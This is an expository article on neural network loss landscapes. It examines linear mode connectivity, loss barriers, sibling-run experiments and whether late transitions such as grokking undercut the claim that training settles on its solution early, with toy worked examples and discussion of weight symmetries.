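# Late transitions in neural network training and the claim that the solution is chosen early

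## Training as a path through weight space

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets these weights by feeding the network examples, measuring its error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, thousands or millions of times. Much research is about what sort of solution training reaches, and a smaller body of work is about when that solution is settled. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this happens early and that the rest of training only refines the solution. But networks can also change abruptly much later. In grokking, the best-known case, a network that fitted its training data long before quickly starts to answer new examples correctly. A transition is a change in what a network can do, or in the mechanism it uses, that is fast relative to the whole training run. Whether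 late transitions count against the claim that the solution is chosen early depends on what "chosen" means. Researchers usually define it geometrically, by where the weights lie and what separates one set of weights from another.

### Weights, loss and the update

Listing all the weights of a network in order gives a vector, w, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that appears throughout this literature, has about 274,000 weights, so its weight space has about 274,000 dimensions. Two networks with the same architecture are points in the same space, with a distance and a straight line between them.

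The loss L(w) is a number for how badly the network with weights w does on some set of examples. For classifiers and language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average over the examples of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A loss of 0.30 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.74, and blind guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. Since every point in weight space has a loss, one can picture the loss as a height over the space, a landscape with valleys where networks do well. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, use a landscape with only one weight, θ, to show how two valleys produce a ridge:

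L(θ) = (θ + 1)² (θ − 1)²

The loss is 0 at θ = −1 and θ = +1, and it rises to 1 at θ = 0.

Gradient descent moves downhill on such a landscape. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and each step subtracts a multiple of it:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The multiplier η is the learning rate. In the one-weight landscape, the slope at θ = 0.1 is −0.396, so with η = 0.1 the next position is 0.14, and further steps lead to the valley at +1. A run that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. A large learning rate can also carry a run across the ridge between the valleys. From θ = 0.8, well down the right-hand slope, two steps with η = 0.5 lead to 1.38 and then to −1.08.

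Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample called a minibatch, which holds 128 images in a standard ResNet-20 run. The minibatch gradient only estimates the true gradient, and its error acts as noise. Suppose that noise pushes θ to the left by 0.2. A run at θ = 0.1 crosses the ridge and ends in a different valley, while a run at θ = 0.8 stays on the same slope and still ends at +1. This is the simplest form of the intuition behind early commitment, but using one dimension makes it look stronger, because with 274,000 dimensions there may be a way around a ridge.

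Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, in addition to the gradient's update. At the peak of one of its schedules, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, so the fraction is one part in 100,000. The shrinkage continues even when the training loss has almost stopped falling and the gradient has become small.

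The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain SGD needs only the current weights and gradient, but most optimizers used in practice also store information about past gradients, called the optimizer's state. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so the weights keep moving in a direction that has been downhill for a while. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses the average of the squares to scale the step. Two runs with identical weights but different optimizer states will take different next steps. A checkpoint, the saved snapshot of a run at a given step, must therefore include the optimizer state and the position in the learning-rate schedule as well as the weights if the run is to continue as it would have without stopping.

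The randomness in training comes from a random seed, a number that starts the computer's pseudo-random generator. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and any random cropping or flipping of images (data augmentation). Kwok and colleagues treat training as a map applied repeatedly, with all the random factors as one extra input. Once that input is fixed, the final weights depend only on the initial ones. They checked this by training two networks with the same seeds and deterministic computation switched on, and the networks came out identical. Without that setting, small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic add some noise.

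The loss also depends on which examples it is measured on. The training loss is the loss on the examples that supply the gradients. The test loss is the loss on examples that the optimizer never uses, and it measures whether the network generalizes. The two can differ greatly. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports ResNet-20 runs in which the share of wrong answers falls to zero on the training images but ends at 8.3% on the test images. There are in effect two landscapes over the same weight space, and a point can be low in one and high in the other. Grokking depends on this difference, because the test loss falls long after the training loss has become low.

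### Interpolation and the loss barrier

Take two networks of the same architecture with weights w1 and w2, and a number a between 0 and 1. Interpolating between them means forming the weights

a·w1 + (1 − a)·w2

At a = 1 this is the first network, at a = 0 the second, and at a = 0.5 every weight is the average of its two values. Each point in between is a complete network that nobody has trained, but one can still run it and measure its loss. An ensemble is different because it runs both networks and averages their outputs. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of mixing in *BUMP* and find that they perform differently. Averaging the outputs of two good networks is generally safe, but averaging their weights may produce a network that performs badly. In the one-weight landscape, for example, −1 and +1 are both perfect, and their average is at the top of the ridge.

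The loss barrier measures how bad the line gets. In the form that Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, proposed, it is

B(w1, w2) = max over a in [0,1] of { L(a·w1 + (1 − a)·w2) − [a·L(w1) + (1 − a)·L(w2)] }

The first term is the loss of the mixed network. The bracketed term is the same mixture of the two endpoint losses, which gives a straight line between them. B is the largest amount by which the loss rises above this line. The difference is zero at both ends, so B is never negative.

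Suppose the endpoint losses are 0.30 and 0.34 and the network at the midpoint has a loss of 0.90. The average of the endpoint losses is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.32, so the excess at the midpoint is 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58. If no other point on the line has a larger excess, the barrier is 0.58. If the loss is cross-entropy, the typical probability on the right answer drops from above 0.7 at either end to about 0.41 in the middle.

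Some papers use an older formula, which goes back to Frankle and colleagues. It subtracts the average of the two endpoint values from the highest value on the line, wherever that highest point lies. When the endpoints are about equally good, this makes little difference; with 0.30 and 0.34, the two formulas cannot differ by more than 0.02. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, therefore state the older formula only for networks with approximately equal losses. This condition matters for late transitions, where one may want to compare a network from before the change with one from after it. Suppose the test loss is 2.0 before and 0.2 after, and falls at a constant rate along the straight line between them. Entezari and colleagues' formula gives a barrier of zero, while the older one gives 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9, which comes entirely from the difference between the endpoints.

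In practice, experimenters compute the loss at only some values of a. Frankle and colleagues use 30 evenly spaced points, and Kwok and colleagues use 11. Entezari and colleagues report the value at the midpoint, which they found was within 0.0001 of the maximum in their experiments. A measured barrier is never exactly zero, so experimenters also have to decide what counts as zero. Frankle and colleagues measure the barrier in error, the share of wrong answers, and count anything under 2 percentage points as zero. That threshold does not carry over to barriers in cross-entropy. Barriers on the training set and the test set also differ. Kwok and colleagues find that the test barriers are slightly smaller but follow the same trends.

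Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is about zero. This property is called linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training has reached. A linear basin is a set of weight settings in which every pair is linearly connected. In most experiments in this field, "basin" has this meaning, though the word is also used in other senses.

Two linearly connected networks can still be far apart. Frankle and colleagues copied a ResNet-20 early in training and finished training the copies separately. The copies were linearly connected at the end, yet the distance between them was more than half the distance the network moves over all of training. Two networks separated by a barrier can also compute the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves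 the network's output unchanged. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 such reorderings. A network and its reordered copy sit at different points in weight space, and the loss can rise steeply along the line between them.

This is one reason pairs of networks with separate random initial weights are usually not linearly connected, however well each performs. According to the evidence summarized in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connection typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. It is easy to overlook whether two networks share a starting point. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that one well-known demonstration on ImageNet, a large image collection, joined two networks that both came from the same pretrained model.

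### Sibling runs

Runs that share an early stretch of training can also show when a solution was chosen. In an experiment they call instability analysis, Frankle and colleagues train one network, the parent, to step k and save a checkpoint. They then train two copies of it, called sibling runs, to the final step T, each with its own data order and augmentation, and compute the barrier between the two final networks. If the barrier is about zero, the noise after step k did not affect which linear basin training ended in. Repeating this for many values of k gives the commitment time, the earliest checkpoint from which siblings end up linearly connected. Because a single pair of siblings could give an unrepresentative result, Frankle and colleagues average over nine combinations, three initializations with three runs each.

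Kwok and colleagues use a variant in which they change one copy's weights once, at step k, by a controlled amount, and then train both copies with the same data order. Any difference between the copies at the end must then come from that change. They can vary the size of the change to test how large a disturbance the network can absorb at step k, whereas the size of ordinary minibatch noise depends on the training set-up.

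Copies made late in training have fewer steps left in which to drift apart, and copies made at the last step are trivially connected. The barrier might therefore fall only because less training remains. To test this, Frankle and colleagues also trained every pair for the full T steps after copying, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a larger image classifier, the results were indistinguishable from those of the ordinary procedure.

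Researchers usually measure the barrier at the end of training, with good reason. At the moment of copying, the siblings have identical weights, so the barrier between them is zero whatever happens later. Soon afterwards both networks are still poor, which limits how much worse the networks on the line between them can be. On a ten-class task, where guessing gives 90% error, the error barrier between two networks at 60% error can be only about 30 points. Barriers can also appear with a delay. Singh and colleagues followed ResNet-20 siblings that separated a few epochs into training (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The pairs at first descended together, and a barrier formed between them only over the next 10 to 20 epochs. Barriers can also disappear. In one of Frankle and colleagues' cases, a VGG-16 from which they had deleted most of the weights, the barrier rose sharply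 after copying and then fell back to zero by the end. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) even defines sharing a basin by the barrier at the end of training.

But the experimenter chooses when training ends. That choice hardly matters for an image classifier whose test error has levelled off, but it matters a great deal for a network that will grok after ten times as many steps, because comparing siblings before the transition shows only that they share the solution that precedes it. An experiment on late transitions has to run the siblings past the change and measure the barrier on the test loss as well as the training loss, since the change appears in the test loss. It would then test whether a late transition happens inside a region already chosen or moves the network to another.

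## What early commitment claims, and the argument from late transitions

The claim that a network settles on its solution early rests mainly on sibling runs of image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues ran their instability analysis on five networks. When they made the copies at initialization, four of the networks had a barrier so high that the error on the line between the siblings reached the level of random guessing. In the fifth, LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the error rose by less than one percentage point. When they made the copies later in training, the barrier shrank, and on the test images it fell below their threshold of 2 percentage points in all four of the other networks. Of these, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were learning CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other two were learning ImageNet.

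| Network | Commitment time | Share of training | Test error at that time | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

At its commitment time, ResNet-20's weights were closer to their initial values than to their final ones, and later training removed two thirds of its remaining test error. Yet the siblings that Frankle and colleagues copied at that point were linearly connected at the end of training, and generally at every epoch in between.

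The percentages depend on the set-up. ResNet-50 committed later when measured on the training images than on the test images, and Inception-v3 did not commit at any step that Frankle and colleagues tried. When they deleted the smallest weights of a trained ResNet-50 and reset the others to their values from early in training, the smaller network committed at epoch 5 instead of epoch 18.

Two siblings can also be linearly connected and still classify some images differently. Frankle and colleagues counted the images on which pairs of siblings gave different answers. For the full networks, this number was about the same at whatever point in training they made the copy, and it showed no relation to the barrier. So these runs settle early on a linear basin, before it is determined which images each network will get wrong.

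### How small a disturbance is enough

Kwok and colleagues made a single controlled change to one copy of a network and looked for the smallest change that still mattered. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier at the end. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only a very large change, 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

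In these results, the network's resistance to disturbance grows quickly at first and then keeps growing throughout training, so the time at which it commits depends on the size of the disturbance. The 3% figure for ResNet-20 is the point after which ordinary minibatch noise, at standard settings, no longer changes the linear basin. Kwok and colleagues found that a larger batch, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises from a small value) or a wider and shallower network increased stability, while Adam and weight decay reduced it. Both are standard in training language models, so the percentages for image classifiers may not apply to language models.

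Kwok and colleagues tested whether these barriers arise only because the networks order their neurons differently. They searched for the reordering that best aligned each pair, and it did not lower the barriers. A better search might find one that does, but they consider this unlikely because the same method lowers barriers between networks with different initializations. They also compared what the last hidden layers computed, and pairs with higher barriers differed more. This is compatible with the count of disagreements above, because two networks can reach the same labels through different internal features.

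### Ridges and the two phases of training

To explain why the timing of a split matters, Singh and colleagues compare training to descending a mountainside with ridges at many heights. Two runs that separate on a plateau or a broad ridge may descend on opposite sides of it, leaving a high barrier between them. Runs that separate further down, on one side, continue down the same slope with at most a low ridge between them. To check this, they copied a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15. Copies from epoch 0 had a wide ridge between them throughout training, while copies from epoch 15 had little more than a bump.

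They also derive an estimate of the barrier. Let d be the vector from one finished sibling to the other, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If H is similar at both siblings, the barrier is largest at the midpoint, where it is approximately

B ≈ (1/8) dᵀ H d

Distance therefore produces a barrier only to the extent that the loss curves upward along the line. This would explain how siblings can end far apart and still be linearly connected. The estimate is rough because it uses only the curvature at the two ends. In the one-weight landscape (θ + 1)² (θ − 1)², the curvature is 8 in each valley and the distance is 2, so the formula gives 4, but the true barrier is 1. Singh and colleagues found that the estimates for ResNet-20 were about the right size.

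If early training crosses ridges and later training descends a single slope, the transition between the two should be measurable. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this transition by training pairs of identical networks on CIFAR-10 and perturbing one network in each pair by an amount of size 10⁻⁷. They varied when they made the perturbation and when they compared the networks. For VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if the perturbation came no later than iteration 2,500 and the comparison came after that iteration. For ResNet-20, the turning point was somewhere between iterations 100 and 500.

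They also measured what happens after the turning point, which is unusual. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for each pair of examples describes how a small update on one changes the output on the other. The kernel changed a great deal during the early phase. It kept changing later, but its distance from a reference point, such as iteration 4,000, rose and then levelled off, so it stayed within what they call a narrow cone. They describe the whole process as a move from exploration to refinement.

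The later changes still mattered. Zhou and colleagues trained networks normally up to some iteration and then switched to linearized training, which freezes the kernel. Later switches generally gave better final test accuracy, especially after iteration 2,000. So even in an image classifier, "refinement" includes learning that a frozen kernel cannot reproduce. Zhou and colleagues tested mainly image classification and left other tasks to future work.

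### Easy and hard examples

All the commitment times above use the barrier on a whole dataset. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measured the barrier separately on easy and hard examples. They scored difficulty early in training, as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for every other), averaged over several training runs. An image scores 0.14 if the network gives 0.9 to the right class and 0.1 to one wrong class, and 1.27 if those two probabilities are swapped.

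They then computed the final error barrier between siblings copied at different times, using the 1,000 training images with the lowest scores, the 1,000 with the highest, and a random subset. The barrier on the easy, low-scoring images was already close to zero for siblings copied very early, while on the hard, high-scoring images it stayed high even for siblings copied much later. Bad labels may explain some of this, since the highest-scoring images include wrongly labelled and atypical ones.

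The 1,000 hardest training images in CIFAR-10 are 2% of the 50,000 in the set. If two siblings had an error barrier of 30 percentage points on those images and none elsewhere, the barrier on the full set would be 0.6 points, well under the usual threshold of 2. An experimenter would record the network as committed before its treatment of the hardest images was settled.

### Three readings of the claim

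Researchers describe these findings by saying that the network has chosen its basin, that its outcome is determined, or that it is only refining its solution. These descriptions can mean at least three different things.

On the *endpoint reading*, two siblings that branch after the commitment time end up linearly connected to each other. The sibling experiments measure this, and the evidence for it in image classifiers is good. The connection also extends beyond pairs. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained many siblings from one checkpoint and took random weighted averages of all their final weights. After an initial phase of training, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the siblings themselves.

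The *trapping reading* is that a run's weights never leave the region they occupied at the commitment time. It does not follow from the endpoint reading, because two siblings can leave a region together. Frankle and colleagues' comparisons at every epoch are between siblings at the same point in training, not between a run and its own earlier weights.

If "region" means a linear basin, some evidence counts against trapping even in image classifiers. Yunis points to earlier work in which the training loss rose considerably on the line between an early point of a run and the end of the same run. Some of those early points may precede commitment, so this evidence is inconclusive. But Yunis also measured the amount of downward curvature and the shape of the loss between two possible next updates, to test whether training enters a convex valley when siblings start to end up connected. Neither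 measure changed noticeably at that point.

A weaker claim is that the run never crosses into a neighbouring valley, but it leaves open what keeps the run in its own valley. A loss barrier is one possibility. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports another, in which the loss along a path stays low but the curvature rises, so noisy training tends to avoid the path. In a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, these curvature barriers became relatively more important late in training.

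Confinement of this kind depends on the noise, and noise may also favour a different valley as training goes on. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) gives a theory in which the probability of finding the weights in a given basin depends on

F(τ) = L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, H is the Hessian there, and τ is the noise scale, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Lower F means higher probability. Suppose one basin has a loss of 2.00 and log det H = 20, and a wider one has a loss of 2.02 and log det H = 10. The two are equally favoured at τ = 0.004; with less noise the deeper basin wins, and with more noise the wider one does. According to the paper, the loss term dominates early and the curvature term becomes comparable to it later, so the selection of a basin becomes more sensitive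 to noise late in training. The formula describes a stationary state, however, which a run reaches only if it has time to move between basins. It assumes the movement that the trapping reading denies, so it cannot be evidence that such movement happens.

The *refinement reading* is that the network develops no new mechanism for computing its answers after the commitment time. This is the strongest claim in ordinary terms and has the least direct support. A loss barrier does not show how a network reaches its answers. The closest thing to a test is Zhou and colleagues' cone, which limits how much the kernel changes, but they found it in image classifiers that had no known late change of mechanism during training.

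### The argument from late transitions

Grokking and similar cases suggest a short argument against early commitment:

1. If a network has committed, the rest of its training only refines the solution it already has.
2. Some networks acquire a new mechanism after their commitment time.
3. Acquiring a new mechanism is not a refinement.
4. So commitment, as a general claim about training, is false.

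The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about a premise. Premise 2 requires a commitment time for the same network on the same task, so we can't use the 3% figure for ResNet-20 to show that a small transformer learning arithmetic had committed before it grokked. The argument also needs a definition of a late change.

Anyone who holds the refinement reading must accept premise 1, because that is what the reading means. A single clear case of a new mechanism after commitment then refutes the reading as a general claim. A defender can avoid this only by rejecting premise 3 and counting any change inside the chosen region as "refinement". The refinement reading would then be only a claim about where the weights are, which is the trapping reading.

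The argument from late transitions counts against the trapping reading only if the weights left the region when the new mechanism appeared. In some accounts they do leave. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, models grokking as an escape over a barrier. If late transitions happen this way in ordinary networks, the trapping claim is false for those networks. If the weights instead drift within a region that contains both the old mechanism and the new one, the network is trapped throughout and still changes qualitatively.

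The argument fails against the endpoint reading because premise 1 is false. A network with two weights, u and v, shows this. Its training loss is (u² − 1)², which does not depend on v, and its test loss is the same plus 2 whenever v is above 1. Suppose a run starts at u = 0.8 and v = 10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay that shrinks both weights by 1% per step. After about five steps, u has settled at 0.99, in the valley at +1 rather than the one at −1. But v takes 230 steps to fall below 1, and the test loss drops by 2 only then. Copies of the run made at step 10 and trained with slightly different noise go through the drop at nearly the same time and end close together, with no barrier between them. So the endpoint claim about step 10 is true even though the transition is late and abrupt.

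A transition counts against the endpoint reading only if the siblings diverge when it happens. We can add a third weight, s, to the example to produce such a case. It stays at 0 until v falls below 1, then moves to −1 or +1 depending on the noise, and a ridge separates these two values. Siblings copied at step 10 now end on opposite sides of the ridge about half the time. But this also moves the commitment time to some point after step 230, so premise 2 is no longer true of this run, because the new mechanism appeared before the network had committed. Here the transition refutes the belief that commitment came early, and this is the version of the argument that an experiment could support.

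There is some reason to expect siblings to diverge in this way. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of how the order of training examples influences which solution a network finds, suggests that every feature has its own critical period, when the order matters most. A feature that starts to form midway through training would then have its critical period midway too. The experiment did not test this, because its network learned a single representation, whose critical period coincided with the start of training. If the suggestion is right, siblings copied before a late mechanism forms could acquire different versions of it, even though they agree on everything the network learned earlier. A late mechanism may serve only a small share of the examples, so a barrier measured over the whole dataset could miss this difference. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that the barrier has to be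 measured on the examples that the new mechanism handles.

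## What counts as a basin when good solutions form connected regions

On the trapping reading, a run's weights never leave the region they occupied at the commitment time. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a region, and researchers use the word "basin" in at least five senses. Two networks can share a basin in one sense and not in another. A network with two weights is enough to show most of the differences. It multiplies its input x by a, multiplies the result by b, and should output 1 when x = 1. Its squared error is

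L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (2, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2).

### Linear basins and convex basins

On the straight line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), the loss is highest at the midpoint (1.25, 1.25), where ab = 1.5625 and the loss is 0.316. Both ends have zero loss, so the barrier is 0.316. The barrier from each of these points to (1, 1) is only 0.016. An experimenter who treats any barrier below 0.05 as zero will therefore find that (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are each linearly connected to (1, 1) but not to each other. Linear connectivity is not transitive, so linking networks in a chain does not show that they all share a linear basin.

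This matters when someone compares successive checkpoints of one run. Suppose a run moves along the curve ab = 1 from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), and an experimenter saves checkpoints when a is 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 and 0.5. The barrier between neighbouring checkpoints is about 0.0009, and the four barriers add up to less than 0.004. Saving more checkpoints makes each barrier smaller. The run seems to stay in one basin when only neighbouring checkpoints are compared, although a barrier of 0.316 separates the first checkpoint from the last.

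Even if every pair in a set of networks is linearly connected, the set need not be a basin in the everyday sense of a bowl. The loss can stay low along the three edges of a triangle and rise in its middle. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore define an ε-convex basin. It is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and in which the loss of any weighted average is at most ε above the same average of the losses:

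L(α₁w₁ + … + αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₖL(wₖ)

The coefficients α are nonnegative and add up to 1. In planes through three fine-tuned text classifiers, Juneja and colleagues saw the loss rise somewhat in the middle of the triangle, even when all three came from the same well-connected group. Averages of many siblings test this stronger property, and the random averages Yunis measured support it in that setting.

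Juneja and colleagues also define the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any piece of the line between two networks. It can be large even when the ordinary barrier is zero, which could happen in a late transition. Suppose the test loss on the line from a checkpoint before the change to one after it is 2.0 at the start, 0.2 a quarter of the way along, 0.8 halfway, and 0.2 at three quarters and at the end. The barrier is zero because the loss never rises above the straight-line mix of the endpoint losses, which is 1.1 at halfway. But between one quarter and three quarters, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and falls back, so the convexity gap is 0.6. Juneja and colleagues used the gap to sort their classifiers into clusters, and it separated them more clearly than the barrier did.

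### Connected low-loss regions

All three zero-loss points of the toy network lie on one branch of the curve b = 1/a, and the loss is zero along that whole branch. They therefore belong to one connected low-loss region, a set of low-loss weights in which some path, curved or straight, joins any two points. These regions depend on the threshold for "low" loss. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but every path between them crosses a point where ab = 0 and the loss is 1. They are in separate regions if the threshold is below 1 and in the same region otherwise.

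In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues find such curved paths between networks trained from different random initializations. They move one layer's weights slightly towards the destination network, then rescale them to keep their variance constant, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks it. They then train briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeat these steps layer by layer, roughly in the order that data pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 they did this at least ten times for each of three architectures, including a small transformer for images. The training loss stayed below 0.1 along each path, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. With more tuning, they kept it below 0.006 for a ResNet-18.

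They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. From these results, they conjecture that all the solutions SGD finds may form a single connected region, though they know of no theory that supports this for the networks they tested. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian also found a low-loss path between two independently trained image generators, and another between two models that match images to captions. With only one pair of each kind, this shows that such paths exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

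These paths are low only in training loss. Along the path that Tian and colleagues found for ResNet-18, the test loss rose while the training loss stayed low. So a network that has memorized its training data and one that generalizes could lie in the same connected region of low training loss.

A path also need not be one that training would follow. In the toy network, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives

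da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

Multiplying these by 2a and 2b shows that a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. It is 3.75 at (2, 0.5) and −3.75 at (0.5, 2). Gradient flow therefore cannot move the network from one point to the other, although a path of zero loss joins them.

Weight decay changes this. At a rate of 1% per unit of time, it halves a² − b² about every 35 units. The weights move along the curve until a and b both equal about 0.9975, just short of (1, 1), while the loss stays close to zero. In this picture, a network that has fit its data can still move a long way without crossing a ridge.

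### Basins up to symmetry

Multiplying a by some number c and dividing b by c leaves the toy network's output unchanged for every input. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) differ by such a rescaling, with c = 1/4, so the barrier of 0.316 separates two copies of the same function. Rescaling the first network to match the second removes the barrier. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues derived explicit low-loss curves from continuous symmetries of this kind.

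Reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its function unchanged, but this symmetry doesn't provide a continuous path between the two versions. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, whose input weights are 1 and −1, can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 and gives the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

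Much larger networks show the same mismatch. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation in number theory, into two classes. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average. Konda then interpolated between the weights of all 1,225 pairs, and accuracy fell sharply somewhere along every line. The lowest accuracy on the line was 82% for the best pair and 11% for the worst. Konda did not align the networks first and attributes the barriers to symmetries. Konda also tried to place the 50 networks as points in an ordinary space whose distances would match the barriers. The fit stopped improving after about 20 dimensions and never became good, as one would expect if the barrier does not behave like a distance.

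Two networks share a basin up to permutation if some reordering of one network's neurons brings the barrier to about zero. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) states this definition formally and extends the evidence to mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks. The usual search method, weight matching, looks for the reordering that puts the two sets of weights closest together, but it needs very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4 before reordering removed most of the barrier on CIFAR-10.

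Being able to align any two networks also doesn't guarantee that all of them can be aligned at once. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of networks can be joined by some reordering, from strong connectivity, where each network has a single reordering that joins it to all the others at once. They argue that the existing evidence supports only the weak claim, though they found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes an intermediate case, where some central solutions are linearly connected to every other solution, but the others need not be connected to each other. In the toy network, (1, 1) is central in this sense, with (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) on either side.

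Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have symmetries besides reordering, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used them to reduce barriers between separately trained models. A transformer passes a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) through many layers, and attention heads move information between the tokens. A transformer's symmetries include reordering the heads, rotating the space in which all the layers read and write these vectors, and multiplying one matrix inside a head while cancelling the change in another.

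Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied these transformations to publicly available, independently trained models. They started with weight matching, then adjusted the continuous transformations of both models by gradient descent on the loss of the interpolated models. This adjustment cannot change what either model computes. For Pythia language models with a billion weights each, the barrier on Wikipedia text was 4.60 without alignment and 4.75 after weight matching alone. The full procedure reduced it to 0.23, so the typical probability on the correct token falls by about a fifth at the worst point of the line. For Pythia models with 160 million weights, the barrier fell from 6.28 to 0.18.

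The procedure worked much less well on OLMo-7B, another open language model, leaving a considerably higher barrier. A low barrier after alignment proves that a suitable transformation exists, but a high one doesn't rule it out, because the search may have missed it or left out a symmetry by which the models differ.

The first and last checkpoints of the sliding toy network compute the same function, but a barrier separates them. A barrier between an early and a late checkpoint of a single run is therefore not enough to show that the network has a new solution.

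### Regions that noise confines the weights to

If good solutions form connected regions, it is puzzling that noisy training does not wander through them. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab explain this by the steepness of the walls around a flat path. Their model is a particle in a valley with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

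The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y, and g(y) describes how steeply the walls rise at that point. Without noise, a particle on the floor stays where it is. With noise of strength T, it jitters up the walls, and the average of x² is T/g(y). Whenever x is not zero, the loss also slopes along the valley, downwards in the direction in which the walls become less steep. Averaged over the jitter, this slope acts like a potential along the valley floor, which the paper gives as

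V_eff(y) = T ln g(y)

If we keep the factor of ½ from the loss, the potential is (T/2) ln g(y), which halves the force but doesn't change its direction. For SGD, T corresponds to the noise scale τ in the previous section's formula for F, and the potential corresponds to the curvature term in that formula.

With one steep direction, the effect is mild. If the walls are four times as steep at one point of the valley, the particle is half as likely to be there. But a network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If 100 of them are each 10% steeper halfway along a path than at its ends, the weights are less than 1% as likely to be at the halfway point as at the ends.

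Di Carlo and colleagues tested whether real networks have such walls by training Wide ResNets, a kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They then searched for low-loss paths between the trained networks using AutoNEB, which bends a straight line until the loss along it is low. Along these paths the loss was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply. They also placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearest end, even over a stretch where the loss increased in that direction. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as the theory predicts.

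Di Carlo and his co-authors had to move the weights back onto the path because ordinary SGD left it. Their experiment therefore demonstrates a force along chosen paths, and the loss might rise less steeply around other paths between the same networks. They acknowledge that their way of finding paths may have biased the results. Tian and colleagues found AutoNEB unreliable, with peak training losses between 0.5 and 1.5 in four runs, although the paths in Di Carlo's experiment did have low loss.

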